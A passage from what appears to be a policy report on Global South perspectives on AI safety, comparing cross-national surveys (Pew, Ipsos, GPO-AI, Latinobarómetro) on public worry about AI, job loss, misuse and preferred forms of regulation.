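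Another speaker, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, gave an example from Malawi, where the local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally into English as saying that she has thrown away water. A model tested only in English might miss that this is an emergency and that she needs to get to a clinic. A test for biological weapons would not find this kind of safety failure.

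Thigo wanted an annual exercise to attack and test models, and a Global South report on AI safety that defined safety broadly to include bias, disinformation, and harm to water and the environment. His complaint about who takes part is persuasive, but his complaint about what the existing institutes study is less so, because a pathogen or an escaped AI agent could harm Kenyans too, and he did not say which tests the institutes should drop to make room.

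Abhishek Singh, who leads the IndiaAI Mission, offered the network support but said his government's "primary objective" was the diffusion of AI, with safety needed to limit the harm. Amir Banifatemi of the IT company Cognizant pointed to a weakness in the effort when he said, "There is no penalty of not being safe." The network can publish evidence of failures, but only governments can make companies fix them.

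### Four types of government, according to Fudan

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argue that developing countries are too different to form a third pole beside the United States and China. They judge a country's capability by its infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions, and its orientation by its strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships. This gives them four types:

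| Type | What the government mainly wants | Examples in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | AI that serves development goals | Most African Union members |
| Rule-balancing | Outside rules for safety and compliance | ASEAN |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Its own technology and rules | India, Brazil, UAE, Saudi Arabia |
| External-embedding | A place in regional and global bodies | Pacific and Caribbean islands |

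Brazil only partly fits its category. Its investment plan is a sign of a government that wants autonomy, as is its support in the 2025 BRICS statement for each country's right to write its own AI rules. But its Senate passed a bill much like the European Union's law, which looks more like rule-balancing. The UAE, in the same category, has no comparable bill and has built its AI industry around American partners. Both countries have ambitions for AI and share some means of pursuing them, but they approach risk differently.

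Kenya would presumably be classed as development-first, like most of the African Union. Thigo's requests for computing power and local-language data fit that category. His objection to foreign control of benchmarks and his call for "sovereign capability" fit the sovereignty-shaping category, and Kenya's membership of the safety institutes' network is closest to external-embedding. Kenya's behaviour therefore already falls into three of the four categories, although one envoy's speech is weak evidence of a whole government's position.

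The typology explains what governments ask for better than how much they fear AI. Its four orientations correspond one to one with its four types, so it is unclear what measuring capability adds. None of the orientations covers concern about loss of control, and the typology treats safety mainly as a set of rules to adopt from elsewhere. India and Saudi Arabia could therefore share a category even if only one of them came to fear frontier models.

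Cai and Guan argue that inclusion requires enabling developing countries to evaluate models, regulate purchasing, build datasets and obtain computing power, which is much harder than adding them to a list of signatories. Kenya has signed the declarations and joined the network, but Thigo says researchers in countries like his still cannot get the computing power or model access they need for testing.

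## How worried the public is, according to cross-national surveys

Indians look either fairly calm about AI or unusually nervous, depending on the survey. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a report by the American polling institute Pew Research Center, found that 19 per cent of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 48 per cent of Brazilians and 50 per cent of Americans. At about the same time, the French market research company Ipsos (2025) found that AI made 65 per cent of Indians nervous, slightly more than the 64 per cent of Americans. Both results may be accurate, because the organisations asked different questions of different groups of Indians.

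The main questions in these surveys are about AI in general, so the answers show how people feel about the technology but not whether they fear a model that escapes control or a pathogen designed with a chatbot.

### Samples, wording and translation

The most reliable way to measure a country's opinion is to survey a random sample of the whole population. Where many people are offline, this usually means sending interviewers to people's homes. Pew did this in ten countries, including India, Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, and surveyed most of the richer countries by telephone.

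An online panel, made up of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, is much cheaper. The polling company picks a mixture of ages, sexes and regions from the panel and can give extra weight to groups with too few members, such as older women. But weighting cannot add the opinions of people who have never been online, and villagers who join a panel are probably not typical of their village.

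Ipsos says that its samples in Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and nine other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, and describes them as the more "connected" segment. In Germany, Japan and the United States, where most people are online, it considers its samples representative of adults under 75. Comparing Germany with Indonesia in such a survey therefore partly means comparing a whole country with the better-off people in another.

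Wording matters as much as the sample. Pew asked people to choose whether they were more concerned, more excited or equally both. Ipsos gave people separate statements about being nervous and being excited, and they could agree with both. Some people also tend to agree with any statement, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence and that is stronger in some countries than in others.

Translation can also affect the answers. Hindi, for example, has no exact equivalent of "nervous", so a translator may choose a word closer to "worried" or to "panicky". The milder word would probably get more agreement.

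### Pew's survey of 25 countries

In 2025, Pew asked adults in the United States and other countries how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April, and surveyed 5,023 Americans in June. Across the countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 42 per cent felt both equally, and 16 per cent were more excited.

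The table gives the results for the United States and the 12 non-Western countries, in per cent. The last column comes from a separate question about how much people had heard or read about AI.

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Argentina | 39 | 41 | 13 | 6 | 28 |
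| Mexico | 35 | 47 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 5 | 43 |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 10 | 49 |
| South Africa | 30 | 42 | 18 | 10 | 34 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 | 11 |
| Türkiye | 26 | 35 | 19 | 20 | 25 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 16 | 18 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 | 35 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 | 21 |

India has the highest share of people who gave no answer, 26 per cent. Only 46 per cent of Indians said they had heard anything about AI, including 14 per cent who had heard a lot, and 19 per cent did not answer the question about how much they had heard.

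This makes India's 19 per cent look lower than it should, since 26 per cent of Indians who gave an answer were more concerned than excited. But even if everyone who gave no answer had been more concerned than excited, India's figure would have been 45 per cent, still below those of Brazil and the United States, the two most worried countries in the table.

Some respondents gave an opinion on AI without having heard of it before the survey. In Kenya, 49 per cent had heard nothing about AI, but only 10 per cent declined to say how they felt about it. At least 39 per cent therefore gave an opinion after learning about AI only from the interviewer, who described it in one sentence as a technology designed to learn human tasks. At least 38 per cent of Indonesians did the same. These opinions can easily change once people use AI or see it in the news.

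South Korea had the lowest share of mainly concerned people of the 25 countries, but 61 per cent of South Koreans were as concerned as they were excited. In total, 77 per cent were at least as concerned as excited. The equivalent figure for India was 58 per cent, or 78 per cent of those who answered, so people in both countries were more ambivalent than calm.

### Indian nervousness from 2023 to 2026

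The Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual survey of about 30 countries, is more useful than Pew's for tracking changes in opinion because Ipsos has repeated the same statements since before the Bletchley summit. The table gives the percentage of Indians who agreed with four statements, including "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous".

| Statement | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
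|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes me nervous | 58 | 51 | 65 | 63 |
| AI makes me excited | 66 | 63 | 65 | 79 |
| AI has more benefits than drawbacks | 65 | 62 | 67 | 80 |
| I have a good understanding of AI | 64 | 64 | 67 | 82 |

The first wave ran in May and June 2023, before the summit, when Indians were the most nervous people in Asia, according to Ipsos' *AI is making the world and most Asian markets nervous* (2023). They were less nervous in the second wave, which Ipsos' *Indians perceive artificial intelligence more a boon than bane* (2024) dates to between 19 April and 3 May 2024. India's general election began on 19 April, when warnings about deepfakes were common, so the lower figure is surprising.

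Nervousness then rose by 14 points, compared with about three points across all the countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, calls this the sharpest increase in any country surveyed.

The increase is too large to be sampling error. Ipsos interviewed about 2,200 Indians in each of those years, 1,800 face to face and 400 online, and it estimates that even its online polls of 1,000 people are accurate to within about 3.5 points. But starting from 2024 makes the change look more dramatic than it was, since the rise from 2023 is seven points. Indians also became a little more positive about AI's benefits as they became more nervous, which does not suggest that they were turning against it.

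The uniformity of the Indian answers is another reason for caution. In 2025, between 65 and 67 per cent of Indians agreed with each of ten Ipsos statements, including that AI made them nervous, that it excited them, that they understood it, that AI does not discriminate, and that people do not discriminate. A year earlier, 60 to 64 per cent had agreed with seven of the same statements, and nervousness was the exception at 51 per cent. The 14-point rise in nervousness therefore brought it into line with the other answers.

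Real opinions could happen to be that uniform, but acquiescence is at least as likely an explanation, although it does not explain why Indians were less likely to agree with the statement on nervousness in 2024. That change could come from a new translation of "nervous", a difference in how interviewers read out the statements, or a real increase in worry. The Ipsos figures alone do not show which explanation is right.

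### The change of sample in 2026

The 2026 figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,000 Indians online, all from the top class in the system that Indian market researchers use to group households. In the three earlier waves, it interviewed a wider range of people in cities and towns, mostly in person.

In the year the sample changed, excitement about AI in India rose by 14 points, belief in its benefits by 13, and the share who said they understood it by 15. Worldwide, attitudes have changed little since 2023, according to the company's 2026 report. Richer Indians with good internet connections are much more likely to have used AI at work, so the new sample probably explains most of the jump in enthusiasm.

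It is unclear whether nervousness in Indian cities fell, rose or stayed the same after 2025, because the apparent fall from 65 to 63 per cent is small and the people questioned were different. Suresh Ramalingam, the head of Ipsos India, acknowledged that the 2026 views were those of a "higher socio economic class", but the headline of Ipsos' *71% Indians Say AI’s Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026) attributes them to Indians in general.

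### Three answers about India

In a third survey, by the American research company Forrester, 45 per cent of urban Indian respondents called AI a serious threat to society. The three surveys give very different measures of Indian worry, with Pew's at 19 per cent and Ipsos' at 65 per cent.

Suppose a shopkeeper in Pune enjoys using a chatbot for his accounts but fears fraudsters who clone voices. He tells Pew that he is equally concerned and excited, so he is not counted in the 19 per cent. He tells Ipsos that AI makes him both nervous and excited, so he is counted in the 65 per cent. He might also tell Forrester that AI is a serious threat to society, because that question covers what AI may do to other people as well as to him.

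Many Indians are both nervous and excited about AI. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 65 per cent were nervous and 65 per cent were excited, so at least 30 per cent must have been both. In the Pew survey, 19 per cent were mainly concerned and 39 per cent were equally concerned and excited. Together these groups make up 58 per cent, seven points below the Ipsos figure for nervousness, so differences in wording could account for most of the gap between the two surveys.

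Differences between the samples could explain the rest. Pew's sample represents all Indian adults, about two-thirds of whom live in villages, whereas Ipsos interviewed only people in cities and towns. In 2025, 67 per cent of the Ipsos sample said they had a good understanding of AI, while Pew found that only 46 per cent of Indians had heard of it. Someone who has never heard of AI is unlikely to be nervous or excited about it, so a better-informed sample should produce higher figures for both.

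Forrester's figure fits the same explanation. People can believe that a technology threatens society without feeling mainly worried about its place in their own lives. "Serious threat" is also stronger than "nervous", which would help explain why fewer people agreed with it.

The results of the three surveys are compatible and can be explained without a sudden change in Indian public opinion, though they might still differ if the surveys used the same question and sample. Pew's figure is the best one for the country as a whole, as long as the 26 per cent without an opinion are reported beside it. The Ipsos figures are better evidence about the people in Indian cities who are most likely to use AI.

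### AI as a national worry

People can be nervous about AI without considering it one of the most important problems. In June 2026 the British research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their main concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included the development of AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, putting it ahead of migration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry.

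The survey included India, Indonesia, Vietnam, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Singapore. On whether AI would make society better or worse, Americans and Canadians were the most negative on balance, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most positive, then the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. The overall figure of a third is an average across countries with very different views, so it is not a reliable estimate for any one country.

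The public can be optimistic about AI's effects and still worry about its safety. Ipsos asked 24,471 adults in 34 countries whether a "rogue" AI program was likely to cause problems around the world in 2023. On average 27 per cent thought so, and the figures were significantly higher in India, Indonesia and China, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023). People in these three countries are also among the most enthusiastic about AI.

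The question was more directly about loss of control than most, and Ipsos asked it before Britain announced its summit. But "rogue program" could also suggest a computer virus, and people can expect something to happen without worrying about it. The result is better evidence that Indians, Indonesians and Chinese people found the idea believable than that they feared it.

### Does the West worry more?

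People in Western countries are more worried about AI on average, but the gap is smaller than the usual contrast between a fearful West and a hopeful South suggests. Pew surveyed 25 countries, 13 of them Western and 12 non-Western if Mexico and Türkiye count as non-Western. In the median Western country, 39 per cent of people were more concerned than excited about AI, against 29 per cent in the median non-Western country. Excluding people who gave no answer raises the figures to 40 and 33 per cent, so non-response accounts for about a third of the gap.

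Differences within each group are much larger than that. In Italy, 50 per cent of people are mainly concerned, compared with 29 per cent in Germany, which is a smaller share than in Mexico, Indonesia, Kenya or South Africa. Italy, Greece and the English-speaking countries therefore differ most from the rest of the West. Ipsos describes a similar pattern, with much more nervousness than excitement in the English-speaking countries and more moderate feelings in Europe.

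Pew's figure for concern in Brazil, 48 per cent, is the highest outside the West and close to the American one. Ipsos, however, found 46 per cent of Brazilians nervous about AI in 2025, below the average of 53, and Public First found them among the most positive about AI's effect on society.

The contradiction over Brazil is more likely to come from the Ipsos sample than from the different questions. Anyone who is more concerned than excited should also be at least a little nervous, so the Ipsos figure should be higher than Pew's, as it is in India and the United States, but in Brazil it is slightly lower. Ipsos' Brazilian respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the population as a whole, and Pew found that 60 per cent of Brazilians aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 32 per cent of those under 35. Online surveys may therefore miss many of the worried Brazilians.

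Japan and South Korea are rich and technologically advanced, but their people are less worried about AI than those of most Western countries. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 69 per cent of South Koreans were excited about AI and 40 per cent were nervous. In Japan, only 46 per cent were excited and 29 per cent were nervous, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Japanese respondents were also less likely than others to agree that they understood AI, so part of their apparent calm may be reluctance to agree with any statement. Pew, which did not ask respondents whether they agreed with a statement, got a less unusual result, finding that 55 per cent of Japanese were equally concerned and excited.

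Southeast Asians are enthusiastic about AI, but many are also nervous about it. In Thailand, 79 per cent were excited and 58 per cent were nervous, while in Indonesia 80 per cent were excited and 43 per cent were nervous. The excitement alone does not show that people in these countries want light rules.

The evidence for China is thinner because Pew's survey did not include it. Stanford HAI obtained Chinese figures for 2025 from Ipsos, which had left them out of its main report. Excitement about AI was highest in China and Indonesia, and fewer than half of respondents in each country were nervous about it. The earlier Chinese samples were made up of connected, mostly urban people. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, even in an anonymous survey.

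Pew's survey covered three African countries, and the others covered even fewer. South Africa was the only African country in the 2025 Ipsos survey, and 47 per cent of its respondents were nervous about AI. Nigeria ranked first for optimism in the Public First survey, which is consistent with its fairly low level of concern in Pew's (24 per cent), but a fifth of the Nigerians Pew interviewed gave no answer. These results are a poor guide to opinion in other African countries, such as Ethiopia or Senegal.

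### Income and awareness

Pew's figures only weakly support the most common explanation for national differences, which is income. According to that explanation, people in poorer countries expect more from new technology because they have more to gain, while people in rich countries have comfortable lives and office jobs to lose. But people in Japan, South Korea and Israel, which are rich, are fairly calm about AI, and people in Brazil, a middle-income country, are about as concerned as Americans.

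Income is a much better predictor of how much people have heard about AI. Poushter and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per person and the share of its people who have heard a lot about AI. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

Greater awareness of AI is at best a partial explanation for why people in rich countries worry more about it. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between awareness and concern is only about 0.36, and it falls to about 0.23 when people who gave no answer are left out. A larger share of Japanese than Americans have heard a lot about AI, but a far smaller share are mainly concerned about it.

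In many of the countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it than people who had heard less. In South Korea, 39 per cent of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19 per cent of those who had heard a little. So although better-informed countries are slightly more worried on average, telling Indians more about AI would not necessarily make them more worried. Something else that differs between countries, such as the tone of news reports, could explain this pattern.

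Age may matter too, because poorer countries tend to have younger populations. In 18 of Pew's 25 countries, people over 50 were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned, though Pew found no significant difference between young and old in India. Ipsos tested whether a country's median age explained its attitudes and found that it mostly did not.

### Growth and trust in government

Ipsos considers economic expectations "perhaps the most compelling reason" for the differences between countries. The countries most excited about AI tend to be those where most people think it will improve the economy. This might explain the optimism in fast-growing countries such as Vietnam, India and Indonesia, where people have seen new technology arrive together with higher incomes.

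The evidence for this comes from comparing countries and is partly circular, because someone who likes AI will probably say both that it excites them and that it will help the economy. Both answers may express the same general approval. The explanation also accounts for excitement better than worry. In 2025, about half of urban Indians expected AI to help the economy, but two-thirds were nervous about it, according to Ipsos' *Trust and transparency emerge key cornerstones of AI usage among Indians* (2025). Economic growth itself is a poor predictor of worry in East Asia, because Japan has grown slowly for more than thirty years without becoming especially afraid of AI.

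Trust in government is a somewhat better-supported explanation for why some countries worry more than others. Ipsos found that many of the countries most excited about AI also trust their governments to regulate it responsibly, and suggested that low trust could explain why Americans are nervous. Pew found a similar link among individuals in 19 countries, where people who were mainly excited about AI had more trust in their own country's ability to regulate it.

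But Japan is a serious counterexample. Only 32 per cent of Japanese and 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI in the Ipsos survey, yet Americans were more than twice as likely to be nervous about AI. Singapore had the highest trust, at 81 per cent, but 58 per cent of people there were still nervous. The link among individuals could also work in either direction. People may worry less because they trust the government, or they may see little reason to doubt the government because AI does not worry them.

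### Use

A final possibility is that people who use AI lose their fear of it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies use AI more, trust it more and are more likely to think its benefits outweigh its risks. These differences remain after the researchers allow for age and education, so they do not arise only because the samples in emerging economies are younger or better educated.

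It does not rule out other differences, such as income or living in a city. The school and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. Stanford HAI reports that more than 80 per cent of employees surveyed in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work. That figure cannot describe the whole Indian workforce if fewer than half of Indian adults have heard of AI. Stanford HAI also notes the opposite pattern in estimates for whole populations, where AI use rises with national income.

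Pew's findings on internet use have the same weakness as those on trust. People who are online almost constantly are more likely to be excited about AI, but this may be because enthusiasts seek out new technology and worried people avoid it. Surveying the same people before and after they begin using AI could show whether use changes their attitudes, which annual polls of different people cannot do.

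The American figures suggest that wider use of AI does not reliably make people less nervous about it. The share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34 per cent in 2025 to 44 per cent in 2026, more than double the share when Pew Research Center (2026) first asked. In the Ipsos surveys, 63 per cent of Americans were nervous about AI in 2023 and 64 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, while millions of Americans tried chatbots for the first time. If India follows the same course, its people may become much more familiar with AI without becoming less nervous about it.

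## Which risks people fear and what regulation they want

In October and November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, University of Toronto researchers surveyed 23,882 people in 21 countries, more than 1,000 in each, for their Global Public Opinion on AI survey (GPO-AI). They asked what people thought of AI and also asked about particular dangers. People in China, India, Indonesia and Kenya were especially positive about AI, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*. India, Kenya and Brazil had the largest shares of "very positive" respondents, according to Voronoi's *How 21 Countries View Artificial Intelligence*.

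Indians were also the most likely to say that a computer or machine would definitely replace their job within ten years. According to Voronoi's *Will AI Replace Jobs?*, 36 per cent of Indians in the survey said this, compared with 5 per cent of Japanese.

### Expecting replacement and still liking AI

Part of the contrast with Japan comes from how firmly people answer. Adding those who said "probably" raises the figures to 75 per cent in India and 43 per cent in Japan. Indonesia then comes first with 76 per cent, although only 16 per cent of Indonesians were certain.

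Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) shows that 48 per cent of Indians in the same survey were concerned about AI's impact on jobs, one point below the average for all 21 countries. Many Indians therefore probably expected a machine to replace them without being concerned about it.

In a mid-2023 Ipsos survey, 51 per cent of urban Indians thought AI was likely to replace their current job (MediaNews4U, 2023). Stanford HAI records from the same survey that 48 per cent of Indians thought AI would improve their job, compared with 37 per cent worldwide, and 49 per cent thought it would improve the job market, compared with 32 per cent worldwide. The pessimists and optimists could be mostly different people, but some Indians may have held both views because they expected to lose their current job to AI and then find a better one. Most Japanese respondents did not expect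 AI to replace them, but only 22 per cent thought it would improve the job market.

In GPO-AI, 82 per cent of Indian respondents had heard of ChatGPT, the highest share of any country, but in Pew's later survey of all Indian adults, fewer than half said they had heard of AI. GPO-AI therefore mostly reached better-connected Indians, who are more likely than farm labourers to work at a computer and have more to gain from AI.

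Newer surveys confirm that many Indians think AI could take their jobs. S&P Global (2026) found that two-thirds of adult internet users in India and South Korea felt AI might replace their job, compared with about half in China and the United States. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* reports that most people in North America and Europe do not expect to lose their jobs to AI in the next few years. But Indian workers ranked second in the world for optimism about AI's effect on jobs in a survey by the payroll company ADP, according to the Free Press Journal's *Indians Second In World To Feel 'AI Will Positively Impact Jobs'*.

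South Africans were less hopeful. In GPO-AI, 61 per cent expected a machine to replace them, fewer than in India, but 68 per cent were concerned about jobs, the highest share of the 21 countries. About a third of South Africa's workforce is unemployed, so people who lose a job there have good reason to doubt they will find another.

### Job fears in Latin America

*Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) is the largest study of job fears outside the West. It analysed answers from 48,403 people in 16 countries to the 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023 surveys by Latinobarómetro, which regularly measures Latin American opinion. Respondents rated on a four-point scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed that robots or AI would take jobs. The study used ordinal logistic regression to estimate how much each characteristic, such as age or schooling, raises or lowers the odds of a more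 fearful answer. The researchers kept a characteristic in the model only if it improved predictions for people whose answers had not been used to fit the model.

Education and political ideology were the most consistent predictors. People with less education were more likely to expect job losses. People in the political centre were slightly less worried than those on the left or right. The left was more worried than the right in 2017 and 2018, but by 2023 the gap had narrowed and in some countries reversed. People in large cities tended to worry less than those in small towns.

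These effects are small, and in every year country of residence predicted people's answers better than education did. The link with education may also depend on the word "robots", which suggests factories more than offices. When Ipsos asked in 2023 whether AI would change how people do their job, 61 per cent of those with higher education said it was likely, compared with 52 per cent of those with the least education.

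The study is a poor guide to whether fear has grown, because its question changed. In 2017, about three-quarters of respondents agreed that AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they created. In 2018, 84 per cent agreed that robots would take their own job or a family member's. In 2020 and 2023, when the question covered only the respondent's own job or workplace, a little under half agreed. The 2020 and 2023 questions are the most alike, and the answers barely differ, although ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Cremaschi and colleagues acknowledge that the wording probably inflated the 2018 figure. They also treat agreement as fear, but in all four years respondents were making a prediction, and the Indian results show that prediction and fear can differ.

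### Jobs in some countries, misuse in others

GPO-AI asked about eleven possible concerns. The table gives percentages for five of them and for people who expected a machine to replace their job. "Misuse" means using AI for nefarious purposes, and "accuracy" means the accuracy of its results.

| Country | Expect to be replaced | Jobs | Misuse | Privacy | Education | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
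| All 21 countries | 54 | 49 | 49 | 45 | 33 | 28 |
| India | 75 | 48 | 34 | 35 | 41 | 39 |
| Pakistan | 72 | 51 | 31 | 31 | 43 | 34 |
| Indonesia | 76 | 59 | 66 | 46 | 35 | 30 |
| China | 70 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 26 | 24 |
| Japan | 43 | 36 | 52 | 33 | 25 | 29 |
| Kenya | 66 | 54 | 34 | 34 | 47 | 43 |
| South Africa | 61 | 68 | 47 | 55 | 43 | 38 |
| Brazil | 57 | 47 | 46 | 46 | 33 | 18 |
| Argentina | 55 | 53 | 63 | 53 | 32 | 23 |
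| United States | 48 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 30 |

Jobs were the most common concern in seven of the 11 non-Western countries, counting Mexico, but in only one of the ten Western ones, the United Kingdom. Misuse came first in six Western countries. The two groups differed more clearly on this than on overall worry, though there are exceptions. Indonesians were more concerned about misuse than any of the other 20 nationalities, and misuse also came first in Japan and Argentina.

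After jobs, Indians, Pakistanis and Kenyans were most concerned about AI's impact on education and the accuracy of its results. Indians were the most likely to worry about their own ability to use AI (36 per cent, compared with 22 per cent overall). Indians were less concerned about misuse than people almost anywhere else, whereas Indian ministers warned more about misuse than about jobs.

Worries about AI's effect on jobs and privacy predate ChatGPT. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries including Brazil, India and Nigeria, reports both.

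### Extinction and loss of control

The GPO-AI survey's list of eleven concerns did not include extinction or loss of control. Misuse was the closest option to frontier risk, but respondents who chose it may have been thinking of fraud with cloned voices.

The Ipsos question about a "rogue" AI program is still the most direct one with results for several large non-Western countries, but it does not mention extinction.

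In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people in seven countries, including Brazil, China, India and South Africa, whether AI was "an opportunity or a risk to human society". In most of the countries, answers leaned towards opportunity, most strongly in China. Mass unemployment would count as a risk to society, so people who answered "risk" did not necessarily fear extinction, which is not mentioned in the questionnaire. There was also no question about whether governments should slow or pause AI development.

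Questions about artificial general intelligence appear to be rare in research on public opinion. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and reports in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found the subject "almost absent from the empirical studies". About 28 per cent of the studies covered the United States, 8 per cent China and 6 per cent India. The reviewers used English search terms and finished searching in March 2025, so they may have missed later polls and polls in Chinese, Hindi or Portuguese.

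*Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024) lists existential risk as a concern in Western countries but not in Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Middle East. The paper is a review of literature in English, not a survey, so it may miss fears of extinction in places where researchers seldom ask about them. None of these sources gives the share of Indians, Chinese, Brazilians or Nigerians who think AI could cause human extinction or who want its development slowed, so they cannot show that people in those countries fear extinction less than Britons do.

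### How the seven-country experiment worked

In a ten-country survey by the manufacturer 3M, 77 per cent agreed that AI needs heavy regulation, according to *Public Perception of AI* (2024). But respondents could agree without giving anything up, and the result does not show what they would sacrifice for regulation or who they think should write the rules.

A conjoint experiment gets closer to this. Respondents choose between packages of policies whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal had three features:

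- its purpose was either people's safety or technological innovation
- either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules
- the rules would apply either nationally or internationally

Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. An Indian respondent might have had to choose between a national innovation policy written by the government and an international safety policy written by technology firms. Because these proposals differ in every respect, that choice alone reveals little about which feature mattered. But each feature appeared equally often and was combined with the others at random. If respondents chose international proposals more often over thousands of choices, it must be because those proposals were international.

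The researchers express each result as the change, in percentage points, in the chance that someone chooses a proposal when one feature changes. For all seven countries together, the estimate is:

chance of being chosen = 43.7 + 12.5 (if for safety) − 2.9 (if by technology firms) + 2.9 (if international)

People therefore choose an international safety policy written by governments about 59 per cent of the time, and a national innovation policy written by technology firms about 41 per cent. Their preference for safety over innovation is roughly four times as strong as their preference for international over national policy, or for governments over technology firms as the writers of it.

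### Where the countries differ

The table gives the results by country in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks results too small to distinguish from chance at the 5 per cent level. The last column comes from a separate question and shows, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national | AI requires regulation |
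|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 | 5.6 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* | 5.4 |

Indians, Brazilians and South Africans preferred international rules, and the Chinese preferred national ones. These preferences are real but mild. Indians chose international proposals over national ones by 5.4 points, or roughly 53 per cent to 47. By comparison, the British chose safety over innovation by about 61 to 39.

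Most Chinese respondents' choices depended on who writes the rules. Their favourite package, a national safety policy written by the government, would be chosen an estimated 58 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a national innovation policy written by the government and 54 per cent for an international safety policy written by governments.

The Chinese preference for national rules is more compatible than it seems with Beijing's requests for an international AI institution within the UN, because Beijing also insisted in its 2023 initiative that foreign suppliers obey the laws of each country where they sell.

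Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and the United States are less willing to accept international rules because their countries lead in AI. This is reasonable, but it rests on two countries, and only people in China preferred national rules. They also attribute the weak preference for safety in India and China to a desire for technology-driven growth. That explanation fits the optimism about jobs in India, but the experiment did not test it.

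Opinions on whether technology firms should regulate AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms to rules written by the government, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that people across the 21 countries in the GPO-AI survey chose technology companies as their preferred regulators of AI, but only 21 per cent said they trusted those companies to regulate themselves when asked directly.

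Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points across the seven countries, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. This makes sense, since a national ban on a weapon does not bind neighbouring countries. Chinese respondents, however, strongly preferred national rules for military AI.

### People who see more risk

People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety to innovation by a substantially larger margin than those who saw it as an opportunity. The margin was also substantially larger among people who considered AI's consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. Lundgren and Tallberg had registered these predictions before the survey.

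However, the experiment assigned policies at random, not fears, so it does not prove that worry about AI causes the preference for safety. People who worry about AI may differ in other ways, such as being cautious about all new technology. If worry does cause the preference, a serious accident could quickly strengthen demand for safety rules, even in India. The researchers point to nuclear power, where accidents have changed public opinion.

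The preference for safety was also 8.5 points weaker among respondents with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among those with none of these. Ministers and senior officials belong to the first group, so they might be more willing than other citizens to put innovation first.

### How far to trust the Indian result

Of the seven countries surveyed, India has the weakest data. A trap question told respondents to ignore the apparent question and select only radio and TikTok from a list of news sources. In India, 53 per cent failed it, compared with 39 per cent overall. India banned TikTok in 2020, which may have made the instruction look like a mistake. The results hardly change when the researchers exclude everyone who failed. If anything, preferences become slightly stronger, because careless answers add noise.

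A more serious problem is that only 5 per cent of the Indian respondents had a low level of education. The researchers gave these people extra weight, in some cases more than 17 times that of an average respondent, so a few dozen people can change the Indian figures considerably. The likely range for India's preference for safety is about zero to six points, and the preference becomes statistically significant without the weights. The survey therefore suggests that Indians prefer safety less strongly than South Africans or Britons do, but it does not show that they have no preference for it.

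The options were also vague. "People's safety against AI harms" covers both a biased loan decision and a pathogen designed with a chatbot. "International" could mean either a UN treaty that India helps to write or rules that a few rich countries agree among themselves, and after Bletchley, Indians have good reason to care about the difference.

### What trust in the regulator means

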